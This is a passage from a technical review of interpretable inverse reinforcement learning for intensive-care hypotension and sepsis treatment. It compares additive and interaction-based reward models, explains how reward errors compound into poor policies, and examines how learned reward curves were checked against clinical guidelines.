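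A reward written as code can express interactions between features that a sum of single-feature curves cannot. For example, the printed BabyAI reward gives 100 when the target is in the square directly in front of the agent, which depends jointly on the agent's position, the direction it faces and the target's position. This rule is still easy to read because squares and directions are familiar concepts. The combined effect of three laboratory values would be much harder to put into words.

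### What additive models lose in ordinary prediction

The closest evidence on how much accuracy a GAM loses when features interact comes from ordinary prediction, where a model learns from recorded outcomes. None of the studies in this part involves a reward or a policy.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over their datasets, the AUC was 0.883 for a linear model, 0.900 for a GAM made of splines, and 0.917 for black-box models. The GAM therefore put 10.0 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order, halfway between the linear model's 11.7 per cent and the black boxes' 8.3 per cent. The black-box figure is an average over four kinds of model, so the best of the four on each dataset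 would probably have a larger lead.

They also prove that if the features are independent, an additive summary of a complex model must lose all the variance that comes from combinations of features. Any model can be split into an overall average, a part for each feature, and parts that exist only for combinations of features. When the features are independent, these parts are uncorrelated, so curves for individual features can't capture any of the combination parts. The best curves are the model's *partial dependence* curves, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value and the others vary as they do in the data.

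In the pressure and lactate example, with all four situations equally likely, the reward has a variance of 2.25. The additive fit is off by 0.5 in every situation, so it fails to capture 0.25 of that variance, or 11 per cent. Selbæk and Hammer point out that this loss is the same whether someone fits a GAM from the start or fits a black box and explains it with curves. But the black box still uses the interactions that its explanation omits.

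The guarantee doesn't hold for correlated features, which real data nearly always have. On the real datasets, nearly half the results for explanations other than partial dependence exceeded the theorem's upper bound. The theorem is therefore only a rough guide to the loss for hospital measurements.

The accuracy gap also varies a lot between datasets. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares GAMs with XGBoost, a popular black-box method based on decision trees. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of 14 datasets with a numerical outcome, but on only 5 of 10 classification datasets. The paper also includes artificial examples with strong interactions between features. In one, the curve for a feature changes shape depending on the signs of two others, and the GAM explains only 48 per cent of the variance.

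### Buying back some of the interactions

The same paper proposes a *conditionally additive local model* (CALM), which gives a feature several curves and chooses between them based on the values of other features. For bike rentals, it has one curve for the hour of the day on working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with one broad peak around midday.

This would solve the pressure and lactate problem exactly. Low pressure lowers the reward by 1. High lactate lowers it by 1 if the pressure is normal and by 3 if it is low, which gives −4 when both are bad. A clinician would see two labeled lactate curves and could judge them separately. The pressure curve becomes harder to read, though. It shows a drop of 1, but if lactate is high, the reward drops by 3 when the pressure falls, because the model also switches lactate curves. CALM marks such hidden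 jumps with a dotted line.

In the artificial example where the GAM explained 48 per cent of the variance, CALM explained 99 per cent and a GA2M explained 71 per cent. The GA2M fell short because pair terms can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once. On the 24 real datasets, CALM was never clearly worse than the GAM. With about eight extra curves, it closed a median of 37 per cent of the gap between the GAM and XGBoost for numerical outcomes and 31 per cent for classification. A GA2M used 14 or 15 surfaces and was clearly more accurate on 11 of the 24 datasets.

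A GA2M's accuracy depends on which pairs of features it includes. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) chooses them using TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. The method fits TabPFN to the dataset, uses an explanation tool to find which features it combines for each row, and adds the most frequent combinations to a GAM. On 79 small datasets, this generally worked better than the standard method, which ranks pairs by how much of the GAM's remaining error they explain. For numerical outcomes, the new method's average rank among nine selection methods was 3.5, and the standard method's was 4.6.

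A GAM made of boosted trees with four such interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost on one collection of regression datasets, although TabPFN itself ranked higher still. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and these datasets had fewer than 10 features and 2,000 rows. Some of the terms that Jia and colleagues select also combine three features, so they are again hard to plot.

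Neither method transfers directly to IRL, because both begin by fitting a black-box model to known outcomes, and hospital records contain no rewards to fit. One could train a neural reward first and use it to find the interactions, but mistakes in that reward could then determine which terms the clinicians see.

### From a small prediction error to a bad policy

A small loss of accuracy can do much more damage in a reward than in a model used only for prediction, where it means slightly more mistakes on cases like those in the data. This is because training pushes the policy toward states that the reward scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake.

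There is a simple bound on the damage. Suppose the learned reward is never off by more than ε in any state. Any policy's return is then off by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or ε/(1 − γ). The learned reward can overrate its preferred policy by this much and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount, so the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound is 4ε with a discount factor of 0.5, 20ε at 0.9 and 100ε at 0.98. It requires a small error in every state, which a good average score on recorded data doesn't guarantee.

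The pressure and lactate example shows why. Suppose again that both values are bad in 1 per cent of the recorded hours. The best additive fit accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the true reward, but 77 per cent of its squared error comes from the hours when both are bad.

Suppose a doctor can choose between a treatment that is certain to leave one value bad and a gamble that either corrects both values or leaves both bad. Under the true reward, the safe treatment scores −1 and the gamble scores −4 times the probability of failure, so the gamble is worthwhile only if it fails less than 25 per cent of the time. Under the additive reward, it is worthwhile up to a failure rate of 50 per cent. If the rate is 40 per cent, a policy trained on the additive reward chooses the gamble every time and averages −1.6 under the true reward instead of −1. It also leaves 40 per cent of these patients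 with both values bad, the state that was rare in the records and has the lowest reward. Adding a single pair term to the additive reward would prevent this.

The results from the sepsis simulator show some sign of such compounding. The linear reward's policy fell short of the expert by 0.65 with a discount factor of 0.5 and by 5.57 with a discount factor of 0.9, about 8.6 times as much. Over 20 steps, the higher discount factor gives the rewards only 4.4 times as much total weight. The rest of the increase is consistent with a policy that moves patients into progressively worse states, although the expert's policy also changed with the discount factor.

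Bewley and colleagues found another way in which the two kinds of accuracy differed. On two of the three flying tasks, the trees predicted the direction of the oracle's preferences better than the neural networks did but produced worse flying. In the hospital data, the linear reward matched the doctors' decisions as often as the GAM did, but its policy prescribed only fluids and ignored vasopressors.

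Even a reward that identifies the goal correctly can be hard to learn from. In the task with two doors, one of GRACE's early rewards was correct, but the agent got stuck because it had no signal that it was making progress. Sapora and colleagues had the language model rewrite the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's path, and the agent then solved the task. Such additions help training, but they give the reader more to check and can be mistaken for goals themselves.

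The most direct remedy is to train a policy, look at the states it reaches, and correct the reward there. GRACE did this ten times for each simulated robot. A hospital can't let an untested policy treat patients to find out where its reward is wrong, so CAIRL relies on predicted next states.

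## Do recovered rewards agree with medical guidelines?

Hospital records contain no true reward, so researchers can only check a recovered reward against existing medical knowledge. Two studies of low blood pressure in intensive care did this. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, showed a learned reward to a practising intensivist. Chang and colleagues compared CAIRL's curves with a reward that clinicians helped design and with published normal ranges. Both studies found that most effects were in the right direction, but the comparisons were loose enough that a partly wrong reward could have passed.

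### One reward for each combination of ranges

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed intensivists and found that they tend to think about sickness in discrete terms, such as whether a blood pressure is acceptable or concerning. Their method, interpretable adversarial IRL (iAIRL), makes the reward discrete too. It divides each feature into ranges and assigns a reward to every combination of ranges, such as low blood pressure with low urine output.

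They used the records of 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III, the database that CAIRL later used, and divided each stay into half-hour steps. Five levels of vasopressors and five of fluids gave 25 possible treatments. With clinicians' advice, they chose five features for the reward: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). Dividing each feature into three ranges gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. An additive reward with the same ranges would need only 15 numbers, but it couldn't represent interactions between features.

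The reward is a small neural network called a deep neural decision tree. Its first layer uses two cut-offs per feature to sort each value into one of three ranges. Its second layer has one unit for each of the 243 combinations of ranges. Only the unit matching the patient's combination switches on, and its weight is the reward. The ranges blend gradually into each other, so gradient descent can adjust the cut-offs and the rewards together. A penalty on large weights pushes the unimportant ones towards zero, which left about 73 combinations with non-negligible rewards.

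The rest of the method is AIRL, adapted to work from records alone. To predict what a treatment would do, iAIRL finds similar patients who received it and uses the next state of one of them, so it only predicts states that patients were actually in. Training starts from a policy that imitates the doctors.

| Policy | Action matching |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the doctors | 73.69% |
| Neural-network reward | 71.08% |
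| iAIRL reward | 64.43% |

iAIRL's readable reward matched almost seven percentage points fewer of the doctors' decisions than the neural network's reward did. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of features rather than the form of the reward, because iAIRL's reward used only five features and the network's was not restricted to them. Most of iAIRL's errors were one dose level away from the doctor's choice. The larger mismatches occurred at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect doctors were reacting to things the five features don't capture.

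They also tested whether the neural network had learned a simple reward that only looked complicated, by fitting an ordinary decision tree with 243 leaves to it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tree's typical error was 0.8. Always predicting zero would give a typical error of at most 1, so the tree captured very little of the learned reward.

### What the intensivist accepted

The intensivist agreed with the main pattern. Rewards rose with blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed vasopressors and fluids are meant to raise. The effects of heart rate, lactate and creatinine on the reward also matched his idea of better health.

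He was less sure about some of the cut-offs. The one for low urine output matched the level at which he would act. The one for low blood pressure was around 47, lower than he expected, but it could still make sense if doctors act at 55 to avoid 47. This argument is reasonable because a reward describes which states are bad, not when to start treatment. But the same argument would apply to almost any cut-off below 55, so his acceptance of 47 is weak evidence that it is right. The cut-offs for the other three features also differed from his. He suggested that their signals were weaker because the treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine output.

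His clearest objection was to the rewards in the middle of the scale. Some of them penalised creatinine more heavily than blood pressure, which he found odd, especially as fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated the training, the order of the combinations with intermediate rewards also changed, while those with rewards near +1 or −1 stayed much the same. The researchers could therefore have identified the doubtful part of the reward without asking an expert.

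The intensivist said that seeing the rewards made him more confident about choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. But he was the only expert, and he saw only iAIRL's reward because there was no clear way to summarise the neural network's. We don't know whether he would have found equally good reasons to accept a wrong reward.

### Sixteen curves from CAIRL

Chang and colleagues fitted 29 curves to 9,404 stays and discuss 16 of the curves. For MAP and lactate, they call the clinician-designed rewards from *POPCORN* their ground truth. For most features, they also marked a normal range on the graph, where the reward should be high. The table summarises their descriptions of the GAM and of the linear version of CAIRL.

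| Feature | Normal range or best value | GAM reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 70–100 | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate | Up to 2 | Drops beyond 2, then declines slowly | Reversed |
| Systolic pressure | 90–180 | Low at low pressure, still high near 200 | Reversed |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 (fully conscious) | Rises steadily | Reversed |
| Oxygen in the blood (PO₂) | 75–100 | Drops just above 100, still high below 80 | Reversed |
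| Heart rate | 40–100 | Higher for slower rates, even at 20 | Higher for slower rates |
| Potassium | 2.5–5.1 | Higher in the range, much lower above it | Reversed |
| Haematocrit (share of red cells) | 35.5–48.6 | Higher when there are more red cells | Reversed |
| Urine output | At least 400 | Much lower below 50 | Reversed |
| Temperature | 36–38 | Highest in the range | Rises throughout |
| White blood cells | 4.5–11 | Falls steadily beyond 10 | Not described |
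| Oxygen in the inhaled air (%) | 21–50 | Drops above 50 | Reversed |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | Up to 55 | Falls quickly beyond 50 | Reversed |
| INR (clotting time) | Up to 1.1 | Drops after 1.1 | No threshold |
| Urea nitrogen | 2.1–8.5 | Drops around 8 | Falls |
| Bilirubin | Up to 1.2 | Drops around 1.2 | Reversed |

The GAM's overall directions are sensible in all 16 cases. Several of its thresholds are also close to the reference values, although the model received only records of patients and treatments. The linear reward can't represent thresholds, and it gets the direction wrong for ten features. For example, it favours high lactate, deep coma and low urine output.

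Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the GAM wrongly gives high rewards to a systolic pressure of around 200, low blood oxygen and a heart rate of 20. They attribute the first error to the model's decision trees, which leave the curve flat, and consider the second another likely artefact. The oxygen error seems the most serious, because training a policy on this reward would do little to steer it away from a dangerous state.

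These papers apply a double standard to their results. Where a curve agrees with medical knowledge, they say the model has captured a clinical pattern, but where it disagrees, they tend to call the disagreement an artefact. The same procedure produced both parts of the curve, so a reader without that medical knowledge couldn't tell which part to believe.

### Why accuracy could not tell the rewards apart

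The linear reward's policy matched 74.8 per cent of the doctors' decisions and the GAM's matched 74.7 per cent, a difference well within the variation between repeated fits. But the linear policy prescribed only fluids, while the GAM's policy used both treatments.

Accuracy did not reveal this partly because most decisions are easy to match. In the *POPCORN* data, doctors gave no treatment in about 85 per cent of the hours, so a policy that never treated anyone would match that share of their decisions. The share of untreated steps was probably lower in Chang and colleagues' data, because they selected patients who received at least two treatments and used longer time steps. But a policy that never gives vasopressors can only match decisions in which the doctor gave none. If the linear policy that ignored vasopressors is the one that scored 74.8 per cent, at least that share of the decisions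 involved no vasopressor.

Two very different policies can match doctors' decisions equally often. In an invented example of 100 decisions, doctors give no treatment in 75, vasopressors in 15 and fluids in 10. A policy that never treats anyone matches 75 decisions. Another policy gives vasopressors in 10 of the 15 cases where doctors did, but also treats 10 patients whom doctors left untreated. It also matches 75 decisions, 65 without treatment and 10 with vasopressors.

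Patient measurements may add little to how often a learned reward matches treatment decisions. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a standard IRL method chose among four treatments for hypotension. Given only the elapsed time, it matched 54.8 per cent of the decisions. Adding 14 clinical variables raised this to 63.2 per cent. Since all 14 variables together added about eight points, a reversed reward curve for one of them could easily go unnoticed in this score.

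CAIRL's imitation penalty makes the score even less informative about the reward, as the experiment without that penalty showed. It would be more useful to report the match separately for each treatment. The linear policy would then score zero on vasopressors, which would clearly distinguish it from the GAM's policy.

### Normal ranges and treatment goals

Doctors' goals for a sick patient can differ from the normal range for healthy people. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) used one hospital's criteria for taking a patient off a ventilator, which allow a heart rate as high as 130 beats per minute and a blood oxygen saturation as low as 88 per cent. A doctor could be satisfied with both values in this setting, although a healthy person should have neither.

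Yu and colleagues built these criteria into the reward and learned only the seven weights that balance its parts. They concluded that doctors paid more attention to stable heart rate and breathing than to oxygen levels. Their approach guarantees that the thresholds agree with the hospital's rules, so the result can't show whether the doctors were aiming for those thresholds.

Even for MAP, the best-studied feature, the choice of reference matters. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a hand-written reward for hypotension that is highest between 65 and 80 and falls on both sides. Above 80, the MAP part of the reward is

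$$r = \max\left(-2,\; 1 - \left(\frac{\text{MAP} - 80}{12.5}\right)^2\right)$$

| Reference | Desirable MAP |
|---|---|
| 2026 sepsis guidelines | Initial target of 65, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older |
| *POPCORN* | 65 or higher |
| *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* | 65 to 80 |
| Normal range in Chang and colleagues | 70 to 100 |

CAIRL's curve falls only after a MAP of 100, which fits the normal range. The benchmark's reward has already dropped to 0.36 at 90 and to −1.56 at 100, so CAIRL's curve would not match it. Chang and colleagues also cite *POPCORN* for a range of 65 to 100, but *POPCORN* describes its reward as staying at the maximum for any MAP of 65 or higher. All four references agree that 55 is too low, and CAIRL's curve is consistent with that, but they differ too much above 80 to show whether the curve is right there.

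The *POPCORN* rewards are also a weaker ground truth than they seem. Futoma and colleagues relied on a single critical-care physician for the MAP reward, which changes slope at 55 and 60. They wrote the lactate reward for a separate experiment, to test whether a model trained for one goal could be reused for another. They never added the two, so the rewards don't specify how to weigh high lactate against low blood pressure.

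Some of the normal ranges in the CAIRL comparison are doubtful too. Many come from health websites for the public, including Healthline and WebMD, and the one for inhaled oxygen comes from Wikipedia. The potassium range begins at 2.5, which is dangerously low; laboratories usually put the lower limit near 3.5. The urine limit of 400 is a daily volume in millilitres, equivalent to only about 33 per two-hour step.

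The range for urea nitrogen, 2.1 to 8.5, appears to be in millimoles per litre. American hospitals usually report urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, which would make the range about 6 to 24. If the records use that unit, the GAM's drop at 8 is well inside the normal range, and its apparent agreement with the guideline is an error.

A reward that describes doctors' goals correctly must also disagree with a guideline wherever doctors depart from it on purpose. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study which found that sepsis guidelines recommended more fluid on the first day than doctors gave.

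### A stricter test

In a better test, the researchers would write down a prediction for each of the 29 features, including units, before fitting a reward. They would base each prediction on guidelines for the same kind of patient and treatment. For MAP, they could predict that the reward is clearly higher at 65 than at 55 and changes little between 65 and 75. For lactate, the reward should be lower at 4 than at 2. For haematocrit, they might make no prediction, since doctors don't give fluids or vasopressors to raise it.

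Writing the list in advance would prevent researchers from selecting only favourable curves. The 13 curves that Chang and colleagues don't discuss include those for glucose, sodium, creatinine and oxygen saturation, which all have well-known normal ranges. They also list a normal range for bicarbonate but don't describe its curve. The range could be left over from an earlier draft, but readers can't rule out that the less convincing curves received less attention.

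The researchers would also have to choose their data processing in advance. Chang and colleagues preferred one way of transforming the measurements over another partly because it gave "more meaningful results". That is sensible when building a model, but it weakens the comparison with medical knowledge, because they may have chosen the model partly for its agreement with that knowledge.

Several intensivists would then judge curves from the GAM and the linear model, some of them turned upside down, without knowing which method produced each one. An intensivist who accepts the upside-down curves almost as often as the others is probably inventing explanations, as may have happened with the blood-pressure cut-off of 47. The study should report how often the intensivists agree with one another, because curves can't be checked against expert opinion if the experts disagree.

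The test also needs a chance baseline. Suppose the list predicts a direction for 12 features and the reward matches at least 10. If each direction were a coin toss, this would happen 1.9 per cent of the time. But many features, such as the liver markers ALT and bilirubin, move together. If the 12 features formed six pairs whose curves always pointed the same way, the probability would rise to 11 per cent.

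A more realistic baseline would repeatedly shuffle the treatments among the patients and refit the reward. The shuffled records contain no information about what the doctors wanted, so if the new lactate curves still drop beyond 2, the drop comes from the fitting procedure or the distribution of the measurements. This test would also show whether CAIRL distorts the curves by comparing real next states with predicted ones. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* includes a similar control. When the researchers shuffled the scores used to learn their reward, its correlations with patient outcomes fell in magnitude from as much as 0.59 to 0.12 or less.

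Repeated fits would show which parts of the reward are stable. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changed the definition of an expert pilot, so that only 6.2 per cent of the experts stayed the same, and learned the reward again. The two rewards ranked the situations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A similar figure for iAIRL would have shown how much the middle of its scale changed between runs.

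Even if the directions and thresholds are correct, the sizes of the effects could be wrong. The researchers could ask the intensivists to compare pairs of patients, for instance one with low pressure and another with high lactate, and count how often the reward ranks them the same way. Pairs in which each patient is worse in one respect would be the most informative, because they test the relative sizes of the effects in two curves.

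Finally, the intensivists should inspect the policy, because a sensible reward can produce a questionable policy. Zhang and colleagues reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 types of situation in which doctors had chosen different treatments, few enough for clinicians to examine one by one. In the two types with the most severe hypotension, a policy trained to raise MAP recommended no treatment. They think the algorithm had learned that treatment made little difference for these patients. A graph of the MAP reward could not have revealed this, because the recommendation also depends on the model's estimates of the treatments' effects.

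### Clinical reward learning in 2026

Recent work has largely turned to other ways of obtaining a clinical reward, including the use of language models. The examples below include useful checks, but none tests a learned reward against a medical standard that was not used to design it.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* draws preferences from doctors' discharge summaries. A language model uses each summary to score the course of treatment from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and 3 to 5 are for survivors, with higher scores for better recoveries. The researchers paired patients with different scores and fitted a reward using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that requires a wider gap in reward when the scores are further apart. The final data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays.

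Three clinicians checked the scores for 150 summaries. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between the language model and the clinicians was 0.910, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.917. This is good evidence for the labels, but the clinicians didn't review the reward itself, which is a neural network that takes in 48 variables and the doses of both treatments.

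The researchers compared the reward with patient outcomes. It correlated with death at −0.57 and with the number of days without organ support at 0.48. The correlation with death is unsurprising, since the scores used for training already separate patients who died from those who survived. They also plotted the reward for different doses. It was lower at high doses in mildly ill patients and highest at moderate doses in the sickest. They consider this pattern clinically plausible but don't compare it with the doses that guidelines recommend.

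Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, have a language model write the reward as a program. It first selects the features that matter for a disease, and clinicians review the selection and the reasons for it. It then writes a formula for the patient's health:

$$\Phi = \delta(t) \sum_f w_f\, S_f(v_f)\, U_f(\Delta t_f)$$

S_f scores the latest value of a feature, w_f is its weight, and U_f shrinks as the measurement gets older. The factor δ(t) falls over time to discourage long stays. Apart from these adjustments for time, the reward is a weighted sum of the curves S_f, so a specialist could compare each curve with medical knowledge.

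Xu and colleagues use normal ranges to choose among the candidate programs. One of their three selection measures favours programs that give high rewards when patients move towards normal values with little treatment. This is a reasonable way to pick a reward, but it means that agreement with normal ranges is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right.

Even if every curve were correct, the total reward would not depend directly on how long the pressure stayed low between the first and last states. The reward for each step is γΦ for the next state, minus Φ for the current one, minus a penalty for treatment. As with potential shaping, all the Φ terms except the first and last cancel, so the total depends on the patient's final condition and the treatment given. A specialist could approve every S_f and overlook this, because it comes from how the program combines the curves over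 time.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still learns from doctors' decisions, but it assumes that the doctors were nearly always right and estimates how much information the records would have to be missing for this to be true. In its example, doctors give treatment A when blood pressure is low, which is a quarter of the time, and treatment B otherwise. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL rates B as better and counts a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

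The method first learns one reward for all patients, then adds the smallest adjustments for individual patients that make the doctors' choices look right. On real hypotension records, these adjustments raised action matching from 63.2 to 89.4 per cent. They can do this from almost any starting point, since a version given only the time reached 90.2 per cent. The size of the adjustments is more informative than the matching rate. It was 13.7 with only the time and 5.6 with all the recorded variables, so those variables explain part of what the doctors did, but much remains unexplained.

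## When a curve contradicts the guideline, what is at fault and what can be done?

Suppose a learned reward curve falls as lactate rises from 2 to 4, as it should, but rises again above 4. Very high lactate then gets a higher reward than moderately high lactate, and a clinician objects. The error could come from the algorithm that fitted the curve, from doctors who treated patients badly, or from records that omit the doctors' reasons. The curve may also be right, and the guideline may not apply to these patients. Each cause needs a different response, so an analyst should look for the cause before changing the curve.

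### The fitting method

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine algorithms for fitting GAMs on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 cases, with five training runs per dataset. Four of the algorithms had nearly the same average AUC, between 86.4 and 86.6 per cent. A boosted-tree model that could use interactions also scored 86.6.

The models' curves differed much more than their performance scores. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida, a tree-based algorithm showed no effect of race, while a spline model showed a strong one. The tree-based algorithm builds each new tree on whichever feature reduces the error most, so it can leave out a feature if others carry similar information. A version that takes the features in turn showed a clear effect of race and predicted about equally well.

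To find out which curves to trust, the researchers kept the real features but generated new outcomes from known curves. Each algorithm tended to do best when the same algorithm had produced the known curves. In one test, the true curve for systolic pressure was smooth, but the tree-based models still learned sudden changes at 175 and 225. In the real data, the researchers had attributed dips in the risk of death near 175, 200 and 225 to doctors starting stronger treatment at those pressures. The generated outcomes contained no such effect, so that explanation may be partly wrong.

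Algorithms also behave differently where data are sparse. A tree-based curve stays flat beyond its last threshold, as Chang and colleagues found with CAIRL's reward for systolic pressure. Splines tend to produce overconfident extrapolations. Neither behaviour is strong evidence of what doctors want for patients in that range. An analyst can count the records in the suspicious range and refit the model with another algorithm. If the curve changes shape and the fit is just as good, the records don't determine the shape.

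### The set of good models

Trying a few algorithms gives only a few of the curves that fit the data well. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the whole set of models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest possible, such as 1 per cent. Researchers call this the *Rashomon set*. The curves are made of steps, and ω is the list of all their heights. If the positions of the steps are fixed, the set is approximately an ellipsoid:

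$$(\omega - \omega_c)^{\top} Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

Here ω_c is the centre of the set, and the matrix Q describes how quickly the fit worsens as the heights change. To find a curve that obeys a constraint, such as never rising, a program minimises the left-hand side over the models that obey it. If the minimum is at most 1, at least one such model belongs to the set.

In an invented example, the lactate curve at the centre gives −0.5 between 2 and 4 and −0.3 above 4. The left-hand side is

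$$100(\omega_1 + 0.5)^2 + 4(\omega_2 + 0.3)^2$$

The second weight is small because few patients have lactate above 4. The closest curve that doesn't rise gives −0.49 in both ranges, which makes the left-hand side 0.15. This curve is well inside the set, so the data barely support the rise. If both weights were 100, the closest such curve would give −0.4 in both ranges and make the left-hand side 2, which would put the curve outside the set. The fitting method would then be a less likely explanation for the rise, and the analyst should examine the doctors, the data and the guideline.

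The same approach can show whether a sudden jump is a stable pattern. Zhong and colleagues found a deep dip near 330 in the curve for the PF ratio, a measure of lung function. They drew 10,000 models from the set, and 7,012 had the dip. Some of the others had an upward jump in the same place. Only about one patient in 8,000 had a PF ratio in that range, so the height of the curve there hardly affected the fit.

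Zhong and colleagues developed the method for models that predict known outcomes. It could probably be adapted to CAIRL, because the discriminator also learns from known labels (doctor or policy). The analyst would have to hold the policy fixed during the search, which ignores how the policy would respond to a new reward.

### The experts

IRL assumes that the recorded decisions were good ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, warns that this may not be true. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to remove poor decisions before learning the final reward. They used records of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted the measurements for each disease into 200 states. Their reward gives each state its own number between −1 and 1, so it isn't additive. The method has three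 steps:

1. Learn a reward from all the records.
2. For each decision, compare the expected reward of the next state under the doctor's treatment with that under the best treatment. Average the shortfall over the patient's stay.
3. Discard the half of the stays with the largest average shortfall, and learn the reward again.

For hypotension, the 25 states with the highest rewards hardly changed, with average MAP going from 68.6 to 68.8. The 25 states with the lowest rewards became more clearly abnormal, with average lactate rising from 4.5 to 5.3. Average lactate in the lowest-reward states barely changed when the researchers discarded half the stays at random. For sepsis, average heart rate in the highest-reward states fell from 91 to 86, but the rewards varied considerably between runs.

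Bovenzi and colleagues also estimated how much different groups would gain from treatment that followed the consensus. Among patients with hypotension, Black patients would gain more than White patients, and single patients more than married, divorced or widowed ones. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, would gain more than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. The differences were only about 0.01 to 0.016 on the reward scale. The study found no significant group differences for sepsis, possibly because its treatment guidelines are clearer. The paper's introduction reports the group differences for sepsis, but the detailed results and the discussion report them for hypotension.

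There is little independent evidence that the discarded care was worse, since the patients who received it were no more likely to die in hospital. The method also depends on its first reward. If that reward favours high lactate, the method may discard the doctors who treated high lactate properly. And if most doctors depart from the guideline, removing the minority who follow it will strengthen the contradiction.

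A more direct test would be to learn the curve separately for different groups of doctors or hospitals. If the strange curve appears in only some groups, differences in practice are a plausible cause, and the analyst can ask the doctors in those groups why they treat patients as they do.

### The data

Good decisions can also produce a wrong curve if the records omit the reasons for them. Suppose some patients with very high lactate are dying and have declined further treatment. If the records don't include that choice, doctors will appear to have accepted the high lactate, and the learned reward may not penalize it.

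*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) examines a similar error in a model of earthquake damage. The model is an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), a GAM made of boosted trees with added pair terms, and it predicts where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely, but the model's curve gave a lower risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and only 2 of them slid. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that other factors protected the rest, such as soil type, which the model had no information about.

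Changing the algorithm tends not to remove this kind of error, because the pattern is in the data. It can also appear in the records of excellent doctors. The best test is to add the missing information and refit the model. When a strange section of the curve depends on 21 cases, someone can look up each one.

### The guideline

A guideline may be newer than the treatment decisions it is used to judge. Bovenzi and colleagues' records cover 2008 to 2019, so a comparison with the 2026 sepsis guidelines would partly reflect changes in the advice. There may also be no suitable guideline. Chang and colleagues note that hypotension has no standard treatment strategy because it has many causes, and Bovenzi and colleagues note that many intensive-care units have no specific protocol for it.

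The reference value itself can be misleading. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) examined a sepsis model for children in which risk was lowest at about five breaths a minute below the normal rate for the child's age. They accepted the curve because healthy adults take 12 to 15 breaths a minute, which is at the low end of the normal adult range of 12 to 20. Their reasoning is plausible, but figures for adults are only indirect evidence about children.

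Anyone who blames the guideline should have a reason that doesn't come from the curve, such as a newer guideline or a trial in similar patients. Otherwise, people can excuse almost any wrong curve by blaming the guideline.

### Constraining the curve or choosing another

If the curve is at fault, the analyst can refit the model with a *monotonicity constraint*, which lets a curve only rise or only fall. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted-tree models with and without such constraints on five credit datasets. The constraints reduced the AUC by roughly 0 to 2.9 per cent. The loss was typically under 0.2 per cent on large datasets, and highest on smaller ones with many constrained features. These models weren't GAMs, so the loss for a GAM could differ.

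A constraint on one curve can move the error to another. In *Monotone models*, Garve asked the developers of InterpretML, a software library for EBMs, to add such constraints. In the discussion, Caruana pointed out that if a dataset has two copies of a feature and the analyst constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint. In CAIRL, a constraint on MAP could push the error into systolic pressure, because the two are closely related.

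The developers later added constraints during fitting, but they almost always recommend editing the finished curve instead. One exception is when the relationship in a physical system is certain to be monotonic. Caruana also preferred constraints during fitting when every feature must be monotonic, as some regulated businesses require.

One suggested way to edit a curve is *isotonic regression*, which makes it monotonic with the smallest possible change, giving more weight to ranges with more cases. In the lactate example, if the case counts were in the ratio 100 to 4, it would replace −0.5 and −0.3 with their weighted average, −0.49, and leave the other curves unchanged. This method would be wrong for body temperature, whose curve should not run in a single direction.

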